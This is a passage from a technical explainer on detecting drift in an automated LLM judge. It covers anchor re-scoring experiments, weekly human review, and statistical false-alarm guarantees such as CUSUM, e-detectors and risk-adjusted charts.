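Li used two public datasets with human scores, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, the change came at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

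In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly more generous model, replaced the original judge without notice. The table shows how many of the 60 runs ended with the verdict "judge".

| Anchors | One anchor re-scored after every | Re-scorings after the change | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 45 | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | 8 items | 112 | 37 | 23 |
| 200 | 5 items | 180 | 60 | 50 |

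With 50 anchors, the monitor caught only 7% of the changes on either dataset. Li varied the number of anchors and the frequency of re-scoring together, but another experiment kept 200 anchors and varied only the frequency. After a change to stricter instructions on HelpSteer2, the median delay fell from 830 items to 430 when re-scoring went from every 20th item to every fifth. Re-scoring more often therefore helps a good deal by itself, and a team can do it without labelling anything.

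The result of 60 out of 60 is slightly overstated. A separate comparison on the same dataset gives the anchor monitor 97%, or 58 runs, probably because it leaves out two runs in which the alarm came before the change. The median delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The change was not attributed to the product in any run, but this is little evidence that attribution works, because a more generous judge raises the live scores and Li's main monitor reacts only to falls.

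In the harder test, Li changed the judge's instructions, telling the same Gemini model to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The lower scores made a healthy product appear to get worse. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset only the judge changed, and in the other half the product also got worse. "Judge" counts as the correct verdict in both halves.

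| Guard window | Correct on HelpSteer2, of 120 | Correct on TL;DR, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 | 115 |
| 150 items | 102 | 119 |
| 300 items | 110 | 120 |

Li's text gives the last result as 240 out of 240, but two conditions of 60 runs make 120. All the errors were "system" verdicts. TL;DR did better because the stricter instructions lowered its scores more, and the anchors reacted after a median of 205 items instead of 370.

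Too few re-scorings can be worse than none. With 50 anchors, one re-scored after every 20 items, and an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, the main alarm usually came about 300 items before the anchor alarm. With a window of 50 items, Li's rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of the 60 on TL;DR in which only the judge had changed. A team that trusted those results would have rolled back an unchanged product with more confidence than if it had no anchors.

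The wrong verdicts come partly from Li's choice to re-score anchors slowly to save money. A team with a few hundred anchors can re-score all of them as soon as its main monitor raises an alarm and learn within minutes whether the judge has changed.

When only the product got worse, the rule wrongly returned "judge" in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset, well within the 10% budget. It correctly returned "system" in 41 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 on TL;DR, and missed the change in most of the remaining runs.

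These are simulations built from stored scores. Li had each judge score every item once and drew all the streams from those scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. Real judges can vary from run to run, as the fluctuating log probabilities suggest. A baseline from a single pass would then be slightly wrong, and a monitor that runs long enough would eventually report a change in a judge that hadn't changed. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces the problem.

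### Ageing labels and unrepresentative items

An anchor's human score is right only as long as people would still give it. If the team decides that a polite refusal no longer counts as a good customer-service reply, a judge with the new instructions will disagree with the old labels, and the anchors will show a change that the team wanted. Netflix's writing experts revise their labelling guidelines when reviewers keep finding the same gap, and Kong and colleagues then re-tune the judge to match. After such a revision, a team's anchors need to be relabelled under the new guidelines. Li recommends periodic relabelling but leaves how often to future work.

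Anchors can also stop resembling the live work. If an update harms the judge only on a type of task that first appeared after the team chose its anchors, the judge's results on the anchors don't change, and Li's rule returns "system" although the judge has changed. Even if the anchors include that type, they may contain too few examples to reveal the harm. Li pools all topics because splitting the anchors would leave fewer in each group and raise the alarm threshold. Li accepts that pooling makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect.

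Replacing old anchors keeps the set current but can hide a decline in the judge. The baseline for a new anchor comes from the judge in use on the day the team adds it. If the judge has already become worse without triggering an alarm, its errors on the new anchors become part of the baseline. The team can avoid this by replacing only some of the anchors at a time and keeping the original scores for the rest.

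### A weekly human review

Kong and colleagues use fresh human labels instead of anchors. Their weekly sample of about 300 texts always contains current work, so it can reveal problems with new titles that would not appear in a fixed set.

Their alarm rule compares the judge with the human raters each week. It scores how well the judge and each rater match the majority label, and raises an alert if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This is meant to avoid blaming the judge when the week's texts are hard. The raters then disagree more, so the standard deviation grows and the alert threshold drops.

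With only three raters, that bar is unstable. If the raters match the majority on 96%, 95% and 94% of texts, the judge has to reach 93%. If one rater is careless and the figures are 98%, 95% and 86%, the judge has to reach only about 80%. The comparison also slightly favors the raters, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. For example, if the judge and three raters each make independent errors on 10% of pass-or-fail texts, each rater will differ from the majority on 9% of texts and the judge on about 12%.

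A fall in agreement could come from the judge or from the texts, because the review covers new texts each week. Kong and colleagues suggest that a lasting drop in the share of first drafts that pass the judge points to a problem with the text generator rather than the judge. This inference is unsafe because a harsher judge, such as one given Li's stricter instructions, also passes fewer drafts of the same quality. Re-scoring a few hundred texts from earlier weeks would distinguish the two explanations at almost no extra cost, since people have already labelled those texts.

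The weekly review also finds faults that anchors and agreement rates cannot reveal. Netflix's reviewers noticed texts that met every required criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural contexts. In these cases the judge was applying its instructions correctly, but the instructions needed to change.

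## How should false alarms be counted?

A team can set a minimum average spacing between false alarms (the ARL), limit the chance of any false alarm within a fixed period such as a year, or limit the lifetime probability of a false alarm. This choice determines how high the team sets the alarm line, and therefore how long a faulty judge stays in service.

A monitor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm at every audit has an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 audits. At 200 audits a week, the chance of a false alarm is 2% in the first week, 18% within ten weeks and 65% within a year.

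No rule can have both a finite average run length (ARL) and a lifetime false-alarm probability below 100%. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, a monitor with some chance of never raising an alarm on an unchanged stream has an infinite average wait before its first alarm.

### What an average can hide

The statistician Yajun Mei objected in 2008 that a rule with a large ARL can still have a substantial risk of early false alarms. Ramdas illustrates this with an "early-alarm lottery", a rule that tosses a coin at the first observation to decide whether to raise an alarm immediately or at the seventh observation. Its ARL is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, but half of all false alarms come at the first observation. On the team's scale, a rule that raises an alarm at the first audit half the time and at audit 19,999 otherwise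 has an ARL of 10,000.

Milder versions of such a rule occur in practice. Ramdas considers a chart with an ARL of 100 that raises an alarm whenever a single measurement exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is lowered for just the first measurement, so that its chance of a false alarm rises from 1% to 10%. Slightly higher limits afterwards are enough to keep the ARL at 100, so the ARL does not reflect the tenfold increase in early false alarms. The chance of catching a shift of one standard deviation at the first measurement rises from 9% to 39%, while the worst-case average delay grows only from 10.8 measurements to 11.5.

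Uncertainty about the baseline has a similar effect. If the team thinks normal error rates of 4% and 5% are equally likely, the CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 has an average ARL of about 504,000 audits, but the true ARL is either nearly a million or about 18,000. The useful figure is the smallest ARL over all the error rates the team would accept.

The objection is weaker for an ordinary CUSUM that starts at zero and monitors a stable stream. After the first few audits, its false alarms arrive at a nearly constant rate, so the ARL approximately determines the whole distribution of run lengths. Still, a 65% chance of a false alarm within a year may surprise a team that reads "one in 10,000 audits" as a rare event.

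### What a quiet period costs

A lifetime guarantee answers Mei's objection, because it limits early and late false alarms together. The usual reply is that it slows the detection of late changes, and the bet against the tolerated rate shows why. With the stake aimed at an 8% error rate, which multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.6 or 0.968, the logarithm of her wealth changes during the quiet weeks at 4% by an average of

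0.04 × 0.470 − 0.96 × 0.0321 = −0.0120 per audit

After 2,000 quiet audits she has lost 24.0 on the logarithmic scale, and her dollar has shrunk to about $4 × 10⁻¹¹. When the rate rises to 8%, she gains 0.0081 per audit. To reach $20 she must recover the 24.0 and gain another 3.0, which takes about 3,340 audits, or nearly 17 weeks. If she had started betting when the rate changed, she would have needed about 370 audits.

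Each audit before the error rate rises adds about one and a half audits to the delay in detecting the rise. If the error rate rose after a year, the alarm would come about 15,800 audits, or 79 weeks, later. The guarantee against false alarms would still hold, but the monitor would be too slow to be useful.

Adaptive stakes reduce the loss. The rule that Li uses for anchors sets the stake to the average past gain divided by the average squared gain, and never lets it go below zero. On the team's audits, it would stake nothing while the running error rate is below 5%, so the bettor would keep most of her dollar through the quiet weeks. But the rule responds slowly to a rise because it averages over all past audits. After 2,000 audits at 4%, the running error rate needs about 670 audits at 8% to climb back above 5%, and the first stakes after that are small. By a rough calculation from average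 growth rates, she reaches 20 dollars about 1,900 audits after the rise. If the rise comes after a year, she needs about 5,800 audits.

A rule that used only the last few hundred audits would react sooner. But while the error rate was steady, it would also bet on every chance cluster of errors and lose a little each time.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas measured the same loss in a simulation. They monitored normally distributed data whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations, with a 5% lifetime budget and 50 streams for each change point. One method ran a single bet from the first observation, and the other kept starting new bets. For the latest change points, the single-bet method's median delay was about 350 times as long as the other method's. They also proved that the single-bet method's delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period before the change.

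### A new bet at every audit

The fix is to start a new bet at every audit. In effect, a new bettor arrives with one dollar before each audit, and all the bettors use the same stakes. Whenever the change comes, the newest bettor still has the full dollar, having lost nothing during the quiet period. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, turn this idea into a general method with two versions. One tracks the bettors' total wealth, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure of the 1960s, and the other tracks only the wealth of the richest bettor, as in CUSUM.

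Neither version needs to track thousands of bettors. If L is the factor by which the latest audit multiplies wealth, the updates are

sum: Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

best: Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

and both start from M₀ = 0. Suppose the first three audits are a correct verdict, an error and another correct verdict. The sum goes from 0.97 to 3.15 to 4.02, and the best fortune goes from 0.97 to 1.60 to 1.55.

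The monitor raises an alarm when M, the bettors' total wealth, reaches a threshold b, and its ARL is then at least b. To prove this, let N be the audit at which the alarm sounds. Whether a bettor arrives before the alarm depends only on audits before her first bet. While the judge's error rate is at most 5%, her bets are fair or worse, so her expected wealth at the alarm is at most the dollar she brought. The expected total at the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of arrivals, which is the expected value of N. But the total at the alarm is at least b, so the expected value of N is at least b. If the monitor might never raise an alarm, the ARL is infinite, so the claim still holds. The same bound covers the CUSUM version, which uses the largest fortune instead of the sum, because the largest fortune never exceeds the sum.

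Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a measure of evidence whose expected value, whenever someone stops, is at most the expected number of observations up to then. The proof does not require independent audits, and the judge's error rate before the change can vary in any way below 5%. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the team can split its money among stakes aimed at 6%, 8% and 12%, as it could with a single bet.

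With b = 10,000, the bettor who arrives at the change point needs to multiply her dollar by 10,000, which means her log wealth must grow by 9.21. It grows by 0.0081 per audit on average, so this takes 9.21 / 0.0081, or about 1,140 audits, however long the quiet period was. This monitor is the same as the CUSUM that tests 8% against 5%, so the delay is the same too.

The sum is faster because many bettors who arrived around the change point contribute to it. A standard approximation that accounts for them gives a delay of about 450 audits. The sum gains this speed by raising false alarms at closer to the permitted rate. At a true rate of exactly 5%, every bet is fair and the ARL equals the expected total at the alarm. An alarm can only occur on an error, which multiplies the sum by 1.6, so the ARL lies between 10,000 and about 16,000 audits. The CUSUM version with the same threshold has an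 ARL well over a million. An exact calculation could lower its threshold, but that requires independent audits and a known error rate. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the stream before the change may be irregular.

Their real-data example uses the Cleveland Cavaliers' point margins over eight basketball seasons. The baseline was an average margin of −1 point or lower, the target was an average above 1, and the threshold was 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. The monitor raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The example shows that the method runs on awkward data, but a single stream with a famous turning point is little evidence of how often the method would be wrong.

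### False alarms by a given date

The rules that Shin and colleagues built guarantee more than an ARL. Ramdas proved in August 2026 that if an e-detector with threshold b drives the alarm, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. The proof changes one step of the earlier one by stopping at the alarm or at audit t, whichever comes first. At most t bettors have arrived by then, so the expected total is at most t. The total is at least b whenever an alarm has sounded, so b times the chance of an alarm is at most t.

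With b = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2% in the first week and 20% in the first ten weeks. The early-alarm lottery breaks this bound. With an ARL of 4, the bound would allow it to raise a false alarm at the first step at most a quarter of the time, but it does so more often.

The bound also holds if somebody decides along the way when to stop watching. The chance of a false alarm by that moment is then at most the expected stopping time divided by b. This is stronger than a bound for every fixed time. Ramdas gives a rule with an ARL of 11.5 whose false-alarm probability is at most t/10 at every fixed time t. On half of the streams it raises an alarm within the first five steps, and on the other half it waits until step 20. An observer can tell from an early signal which kind of stream it is. If the observer watches the first kind for five steps and the second for one, the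 average watch lasts three steps, so applying the t/10 limit to the average would give 30%. The actual chance of a false alarm is 50%. Managers who keep a monitor running longer when something looks suspicious are choosing their period in this way.

Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule obeying the bound for every such choice of period is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. A team that wants this guarantee therefore loses nothing by using only e-detectors. Rules that guarantee only the ARL correspond to a weaker kind of process. An average of these processes need not be of the same kind, which makes them hard to build on.

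A theoretical example shows how little an ARL requirement restricts a rule. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, constructs a problem in which no bet can grow at a steady positive rate after the change. A rule can still exploit the ARL criterion, keeping its ARL just above any chosen value with a worst-case average delay of at most two observations. If the rule must also satisfy the t/b bound, this kind of exploitation no longer works, and the achievable delay depends on how fast a bet can grow.

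The team can use the bound to limit false alarms over a fixed period. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year of 10,400 audits to at most 5%, it sets b to 20 × 10,400 = 208,000. The threshold of 10,000 gave no useful yearly limit. On the one-bettor formula, the higher threshold raises the delay from 1,140 audits to about 1,520, which adds less than two weeks.

### A lifetime guarantee with restarts

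New bets can also come with a lifetime guarantee if later bets start with less money. Shin and colleagues note that it is enough for the starting amounts to add up to no more than one dollar over the whole future. The team can picture keeping most of a single dollar in reserve and using a small part of it to start a new bet at each audit. Quiet weeks cannot reduce the money still in reserve. The total is then an e-process, and an alarm at 20 dollars has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

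Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give explicit weights. The bet that starts at audit s receives

c / [s × (1 + ln s)²]

of a dollar, where the constant c makes the weights add up to one and is about 0.59. A bettor who arrives after 2,000 quiet audits receives about 1/250,000 of a dollar. She has to multiply it by five million to reach 20 dollars, which takes about 1,910 audits. After a year of quiet the figure is about 2,160, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period instead of in proportion to it.

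The table compares the rules for a rise in the error rate to 8%. All the lifetime rules have a 5% false-alarm budget, and the guarantees apply to any error rate up to 5%. The last three rows count only the bettor who arrives at the change point. Adding up all the bettors' wealth would lower the figure in each of these rows by roughly 700 audits.

| Rule | Guarantee | Delay, rise after 2,000 audits | Delay, rise after 10,400 audits |
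|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, fixed stake | Lifetime, 5% | 3,340 | 15,800 |
| One bet, adaptive stake | Lifetime, 5% | about 1,900 | about 5,800 |
| New weighted bet at every audit | Lifetime, 5% | 1,910 | 2,160 |
| New full bet at every audit, b = 208,000 | 5% in the first year | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| New full bet at every audit, b = 10,000 | ARL of at least 10,000 | 1,140 | 1,140 |

Much of the case against lifetime guarantees applies only to the single fixed bet. With weighted restarts, the team would detect a change about two weeks later under the guarantee than under the yearly limit if the change comes after ten weeks, and about three weeks later if it comes after a year. Saha and Ramdas describe the extra delay as a minor term when the logarithm of the change time is small compared with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the lifetime budget. For the team, the logarithm of the change time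 is much larger (7.6 for a change time of 2,000, against 3.0 for a 1/α of 20), so most of its delay comes from not knowing when the change will come.

Better bets would not remove this extra delay. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for the kind of late change they study, no rule with a lifetime guarantee can have a delay much below ln T / D, where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is Lorden's limit with the change time T in place of the ARL.

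Saha and Ramdas identify a harsher consequence for teams that want to detect any change from an unknown baseline instead of a rise above a fixed limit. A judge that has always erred on 8% of tasks counts as unchanged, so a rule with a 5% lifetime false-alarm budget must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm about it. After a rise from 4% to 8%, the data look more and more like those from a judge that always erred at 8% but had a lucky start. Some of these rises will therefore never trigger an alarm, which makes the average delay infinite. A fixed limit avoids this problem because an error rate above it is a fault regardless of when it began.

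### A comparison on unchanged streams

Of these comparisons, only Li's uses scores from real language-model judges. Li ran three monitors on identical streams of anchor re-scorings from the HelpSteer2 and TL;DR datasets, with 60 streams for each condition. The monitors were Li's e-process, with a 10% lifetime budget; the rolling z-test, repeated after every re-scoring at the 5% level; and the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that adds up deviations from the average. Li set the Page–Hinkley threshold on 60 separate unchanged streams so that about 10% of them would raise an alarm.

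In the table, the first figure in each cell is for HelpSteer2 and the second is for TL;DR.

| | Rolling z-test | Calibrated Page–Hinkley | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unchanged streams | 75%, 67% | 8%, 3% | 3%, 3% |
| Detected: slightly more generous model | 73%, 83% | 8%, 40% | 97%, 83% |
| Detected: stricter instructions | 73%, 83% | 65%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Detected: artificial drop of 0.25 | 73%, 83% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |

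The z-test's detection rate is the same for all three changes because it is the share of runs in which the test had not already raised an alarm before the change. The test raised an early alarm in 16 of the 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 of the 60 on TL;DR. It raised an alarm after the change in all the remaining runs, which gives detection rates of 73% and 83%. Its median delays of 40 to 168 items are shorter than the e-process's 120 to 555, but many of the alarms after the change might have come without it.

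The e-process and the Page–Hinkley test did not differ clearly in false alarms. The rates of 3% and 8% correspond to two and five of the 60 streams, with 95% intervals of 0.4% to 11.5% and 3% to 18%. The e-process was better at detecting the more generous model on both datasets and the stricter instructions on HelpSteer2. Li claims that it had the shortest delay for every change among the monitors that controlled false alarms. On TL;DR, however, the median delay for the more generous model was 550 items for the Page–Hinkley test and 555 for the e-process, although the Page–Hinkley test caught fewer than half as many of the changes.

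The evidence for the detection rates is limited because it comes from only two datasets, which used the same Gemini judges, replacement model and edit to the instructions. The 60 runs in each condition drew repeatedly on one stored set of about 1,500 scored items, so they show how much chance differences in item order affect the results, but not how other judges would behave. The z-test's failure generalises much better, because it results from testing repeatedly without correction and appears in every simulation of that practice described so far.

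The comparison also barely tests the quiet period before a change. The change always came at item 300, when the monitor had seen only 60 re-scorings. Li's e-process is a single bet with an adaptive stake, which detects changes more slowly after a long quiet period, and Li did not compare it with an e-detector. The Page–Hinkley threshold was right for streams of 1,200 items, but its false alarms would keep accumulating on longer ones.

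### What a restart does to the budget

The team restarts its monitor after every alarm and every planned update to the judge. A false-alarm guarantee for one run does not automatically cover the whole series of runs.

With a 5% lifetime budget for each run, restarting after a false alarm adds little to the expected number of false alarms. If the judge stays healthy, the chance of one false alarm is at most 5%, the chance of two is at most 0.25%, and the expected total is below 0.053. Planned restarts can add much more. A team that updates its judge every month starts 12 runs a year, so its chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

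To keep a 5% limit on the whole series, the team can give each run a share of that 5%, for example in proportion to 1/j² for run j. By the tenth run the alarm line is about 3,300 dollars instead of 20, and even a bettor who starts at the change point needs about 1,000 audits instead of 370. The more often the team updates its judge, the more audits it would then need to detect a change.

An e-detector handles restarts better. By Ramdas's inequality, b times the chance of a false alarm in each run is at most the run's expected length, even if the team decides during the run when to end it. Summed over all runs, b times the expected number of false alarms is at most the total number of audits. With b = 208,000, the team can therefore expect at most 0.05 false alarms a year, however often it restarts. With b = 10,000, the limit is about one a year. These limits are yearly, so the false-alarm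 budget never runs out. Each new run must use only new audits, because audits that have already triggered an alarm are no longer a fair sample.

Mei's objection is strongest for a monitor that restarts every few weeks, because it is always in its early period and never reaches the long waits that raise the average. If the team restarted the scaled-up lottery every 2,000 audits, half of the runs would begin with a false alarm, even though the ARL is 10,000. With an e-detector at b = 10,000, at most 20% of runs would have a false alarm.

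A team may also dismiss a genuine alarm and restart the monitor while the judge is still faulty. A headstart, which Lucas and Crosier studied for CUSUM charts in 1982, shortens the wait for the next alarm, and the money-counting proof shows that it lowers the guaranteed ARL only slightly. Suppose the new run starts with 100 dollars, half of the 10,000-dollar threshold on the logarithmic scale. The expected total at a false alarm is then at most 100 plus the expected number of audits, so the guaranteed ARL falls from 10,000 to 9,900. If the judge still errs on 8% of tasks, the money has to grow a hundredfold instead of ten-thousandfold, and the wait for the next alarm is about 570 audits instead of 1,140.

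## Which error rate should be watched?

The CUSUM and the e-detector respond to the judge's current error rate, its rate on the tasks arriving now. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor instead bounds the running error rate, the average over all audits since monitoring began. After a sudden change, the current and running rates can differ for months. A team also has to decide whether to follow one rate for all its work or a separate rate for each type of task. A fault confined to one type may never trigger an alarm on the overall rate.

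### What the running error rate is good for

In the worked example, the judge errs on 4% of tasks for 2,000 audits and on 8% afterwards. After n more audits, the running error rate is on average

(80 + 0.08n) / (2,000 + n)

and it passes 5% when n reaches 667. The judge has then been erring at twice its baseline rate for more than three weeks, and this figure makes no allowance for chance. A monitor has to wait until the lower confidence bound passes 5%. With the mixture empirical-Bernstein bound from earlier, that takes roughly 2,300 audits. A longer quiet period makes matters worse, because every three audits at 4% offset one audit at 8%. If the rise comes after a year, the true running rate needs 3,467 audits, or 17 weeks, to pass 5%.

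The running rate also recovers slowly. Suppose the team repairs the judge after 2,000 audits at an 8% error rate, when the running rate is 6%. The judge's error rate returns to 4%, but the running rate stays above 5% for another 4,000 audits.

Some questions do concern the running rate. If a contract guarantees that no more than 5% of the year's verdicts will be wrong, the average over the year matters, and a bad fortnight after ten good months does not break the guarantee. A team can also use the running rate to estimate how many wrong verdicts it has sent out. At 10,000 tasks a week and a 4% error rate, that is about 4,000 in ten weeks.

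Surgeons have debated the same choice. A popular chart of their results, the variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), plots total expected deaths minus actual deaths since monitoring began. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, point out that a surgeon can "build up credit" on this chart, so a later decline starts far from the alarm limit. The limits also widen with time, so the chart is better at detecting a problem present from the start than one that develops later.

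Steiner and Woodall compared the VLAD with a CUSUM in four scenarios. They simulated 10,000 CUSUM charts for each scenario and took the VLAD figures from an earlier article that used the same scenarios. In one, the expected death rate was 10% and six patients in a row died just before the 100th. At patient 100, every CUSUM was above its limit, compared with 32% of the VLADs. At patient 150, 37% of the CUSUMs were still above their limits, compared with 1% of the VLADs, because Steiner and Woodall did not reset the CUSUMs after an alarm. In another scenario, the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after patient 100. By patient 200, only 12% of the CUSUMs and 7% of the VLADs were above their limits, so neither chart was good at finding a small rise quickly. The VLAD was more likely to detect a rise only in the first 50 patients of a scenario in which the death rate was 2% from the start instead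 of the expected 1%.

They recommend showing surgeons the VLAD, which is easy to read, and running a CUSUM in the background to trigger alarms. Similarly, a team using an automated judge can report the running error rate and base its alarm on the current error rate.

### Following the current rate

The simplest way to follow the current error rate is to look only at recent audits. If the rate rises to 8%, the average error rate over the last 1,000 audits passes 5% after 250 audits at the new rate, however long the quiet period was. A team can guarantee a limit on false alarms if it accounts for the repeated looks. Suppose the alarm goes off at 80 errors in the last 1,000 audits. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of that at any one look is about 1 in 28,000, so the chance of a false alarm within t looks is at most t/28,000. The average run length (ARL) before a false alarm is therefore at least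 about 14,000 audits. After a rise to 8%, 1,000 audits contain 80 errors on average, so the delay is roughly 1,000 audits.

A fixed window suits only one size of change. A rise to 20% would show up in a much shorter window, and a rise to 6% needs a longer one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method that uses every window length, so none has to be chosen. One confidence sequence runs forward from the first audit. After each new audit, the method builds another that starts from that audit and works backward through the data. When the error rate rises, the forward sequence has already settled around the old rate, and the early part of the backward sequence settles around the new one. The method raises an alarm when the two sequences have no error rate in common.

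If each sequence has a chance α of missing the true rate, the ARL is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. Guaranteeing an ARL of 10,000 audits therefore requires an α of about 1 in 20,000. Once the quiet period is long enough to estimate the old rate well, making it longer does not raise the bound on the average delay. A detector that uses only the forward sequence keeps its lifetime false-alarm probability at α, but when the quiet period is long, its delay grows roughly with the square root of that period's length.

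The backward sequences also estimate the change point as the place where the forward and backward ranges are furthest apart. The team can compare the estimated date with the provider's announcements and re-grade only the work that came after it. Shekhar and Ramdas prove nothing about the estimate's accuracy, but it was close in most of their simulations. In one simulation, the mean rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and in the run they plot, the alarm came 464 observations later. The delay grows with the inverse square of the change, so a rise from 4% to 8%, which is only about 0.2 standard deviations of a single audit, would take about four times as long to detect.

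Reading a stream backward usually requires independent observations, but a later method by Shekhar and Ramdas, from *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023), does not. It starts a new forward confidence sequence at every observation and raises an alarm when no single value lies inside all of them. The ARL is at least 1/α, about twice the earlier guarantee for the same α. The method generalizes a 1971 result of Lorden's, which starts a new test at every observation. Giving later sequences a smaller share of the error budget replaces the ARL guarantee with a lifetime guarantee. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the quiet period, as it does for weighted restarts.

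Both methods work without a fixed limit because they compare the judge's recent record with its own past. This can make detection slow. Suppose α is 1 in 10,000 and the team uses the binomial betting sequence. After 2,000 audits at a 4% error rate, the first sequence still includes every rate between 2.1% and 6.7%. If the true rate then rises to 8%, a sequence that starts at the change point needs roughly 11,600 audits, more than a year's worth, to rule out every rate up to 6.7%. After a quiet year, the first sequence's upper end would be 5.1%, and the delay would be about 1,800 audits. A long quiet period therefore helps a monitor that has to learn the baseline, but it badly slows a single bet against a fixed limit.

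If the team declares that any rate up to 5% is acceptable, the new sequence only has to rule out rates up to 5%, which takes about 1,650 audits regardless of the quiet period. An e-detector with its stake tuned for a rate of 8% needs about 1,140 for the same guarantee, so not having to guess the new rate takes about 500 more audits.

A method that looks for any change will also raise an alarm when the judge improves. For deployed models, Shekhar and Ramdas use only the upper limits of the forward sequence and the lower limits of the backward ones, so only a rise in the error rate triggers an alarm. They tested this version on a simple simulated classifier whose loss rose by about 0.16, four times the rise in the worked example.

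### When the mix of tasks moves

Tracking the current error rate does not show why it changed. In the earlier example, the judge had a 2% error rate on easy (short) tasks and 12% on hard (long) ones. When the share of hard tasks grew from 20% to 60%, the overall rate doubled to 8%, although the judge had not changed.

The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose refund requests, an easy kind of task, make up 5% of the work, and the judge's error rate on them jumps from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises by 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 points, to 4.9%. This is still below the tolerated rate, so a monitor on the overall rate would miss the problem.

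If the team records the type of each task, it can split a rise in the overall rate into a part due to the mix and a part due to the judge. The method is to ask what the error rate would have been if the old judge had graded the new work:

mix part = Σ (new share − old share) × old error rate

judge part = Σ new share × (new error rate − old error rate)

with each sum running over the task types. Suppose the hard share has grown from 20% to 40%, the judge still errs on 2% of easy tasks, and its error rate on hard ones has risen from 12% to 17%. The overall rate has gone from 4% to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 17% = 8%. On the new mix, the old judge would have erred on 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%. The mix therefore accounts for two points of the rise and the judge for the other two. Restoring the old judge would help, but the rate would still be above 5%.

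The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the team first calculates the new judge's error rate on the old mix, the judge part is only 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, and the mix part is 3 points. One point of the rise comes from the judge getting worse on the tasks that became more common, and the calculation alone is not enough to assign it to either cause. The new mix is better for deciding on a repair, since the repaired judge will face the new work.

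The mix part is also more precise than the judge part. The team knows the type of every task, audited or not, so it knows the new shares almost exactly, but it has to estimate the new error rates from audits. With four weeks of audits after the change and the first 2,000 audits as a baseline, the standard error is about 0.3 points for the mix part and 1.1 points for the judge part. A judge part of two points is therefore weak evidence by itself, and re-scoring an anchor set would be a faster check.

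### Setting each case's expected rate

Heart surgeons face a changing mix too, because some patients are far more likely to die than others. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, build the patient's risk into the CUSUM, so that the chart compares each outcome with what was expected for that patient. For a judge, let p be the error rate that the team expects on a task of this kind, and let R be the increase in the odds of an error that it wants to detect. The scores are

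error: ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

correct verdict: −ln(1 − p + Rp)

and the chart adds them up, with the usual reset to zero. With R = 2, an error on an easy task (p = 2%) adds 0.67 and a correct verdict subtracts 0.02. On a hard task (p = 12%), an error adds 0.58 and a correct verdict subtracts 0.11. An error on an easy task counts for more because it is more surprising, and a correct verdict on a hard task earns more credit.

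These scores are log-likelihood ratios, so a threshold of b still guarantees an ARL of eᵇ if the expected rates are right. If the share of hard items grows to 60% but the judge stays the same, the sum drifts down by 0.02 per audit and keeps returning to zero. In this case, the ordinary CUSUM would raise an alarm within about three weeks.

Steiner and colleagues used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, with 461 deaths (6.6%) within 30 days. They estimated each patient's risk of death from the Parsonnet score, which combines factors such as age, diabetes and kidney function, using a model fitted to the 2,218 operations of the first two years. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%. At the lowest risk, a death added 0.67 to the sum. For a patient with a Parsonnet score of 50, a death added only 0.26, and survival subtracted 0.43.

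They set the alarm limit at 4.5. In general, that limit guarantees an ARL of only 90 patients, but they calculated about 9,600 for this group of patients, or one false alarm in nine years. They ran a second chart to detect a halving of the odds, because a chart that looks for deterioration becomes less sensitive if performance has improved and nobody has updated the expected rates. A chart that monitors a judge has the same problem after a successful update.

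The trainee surgeons show why the adjustment matters. They operated on the simpler cases, and when an operation ran into serious trouble, a consultant took over and the case went on the consultant's record. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, and an unadjusted CUSUM suggested that they were much better than their colleagues. Similarly, if a team sends difficult tasks to people, its judge's error rate will fall even if the judge doesn't improve.

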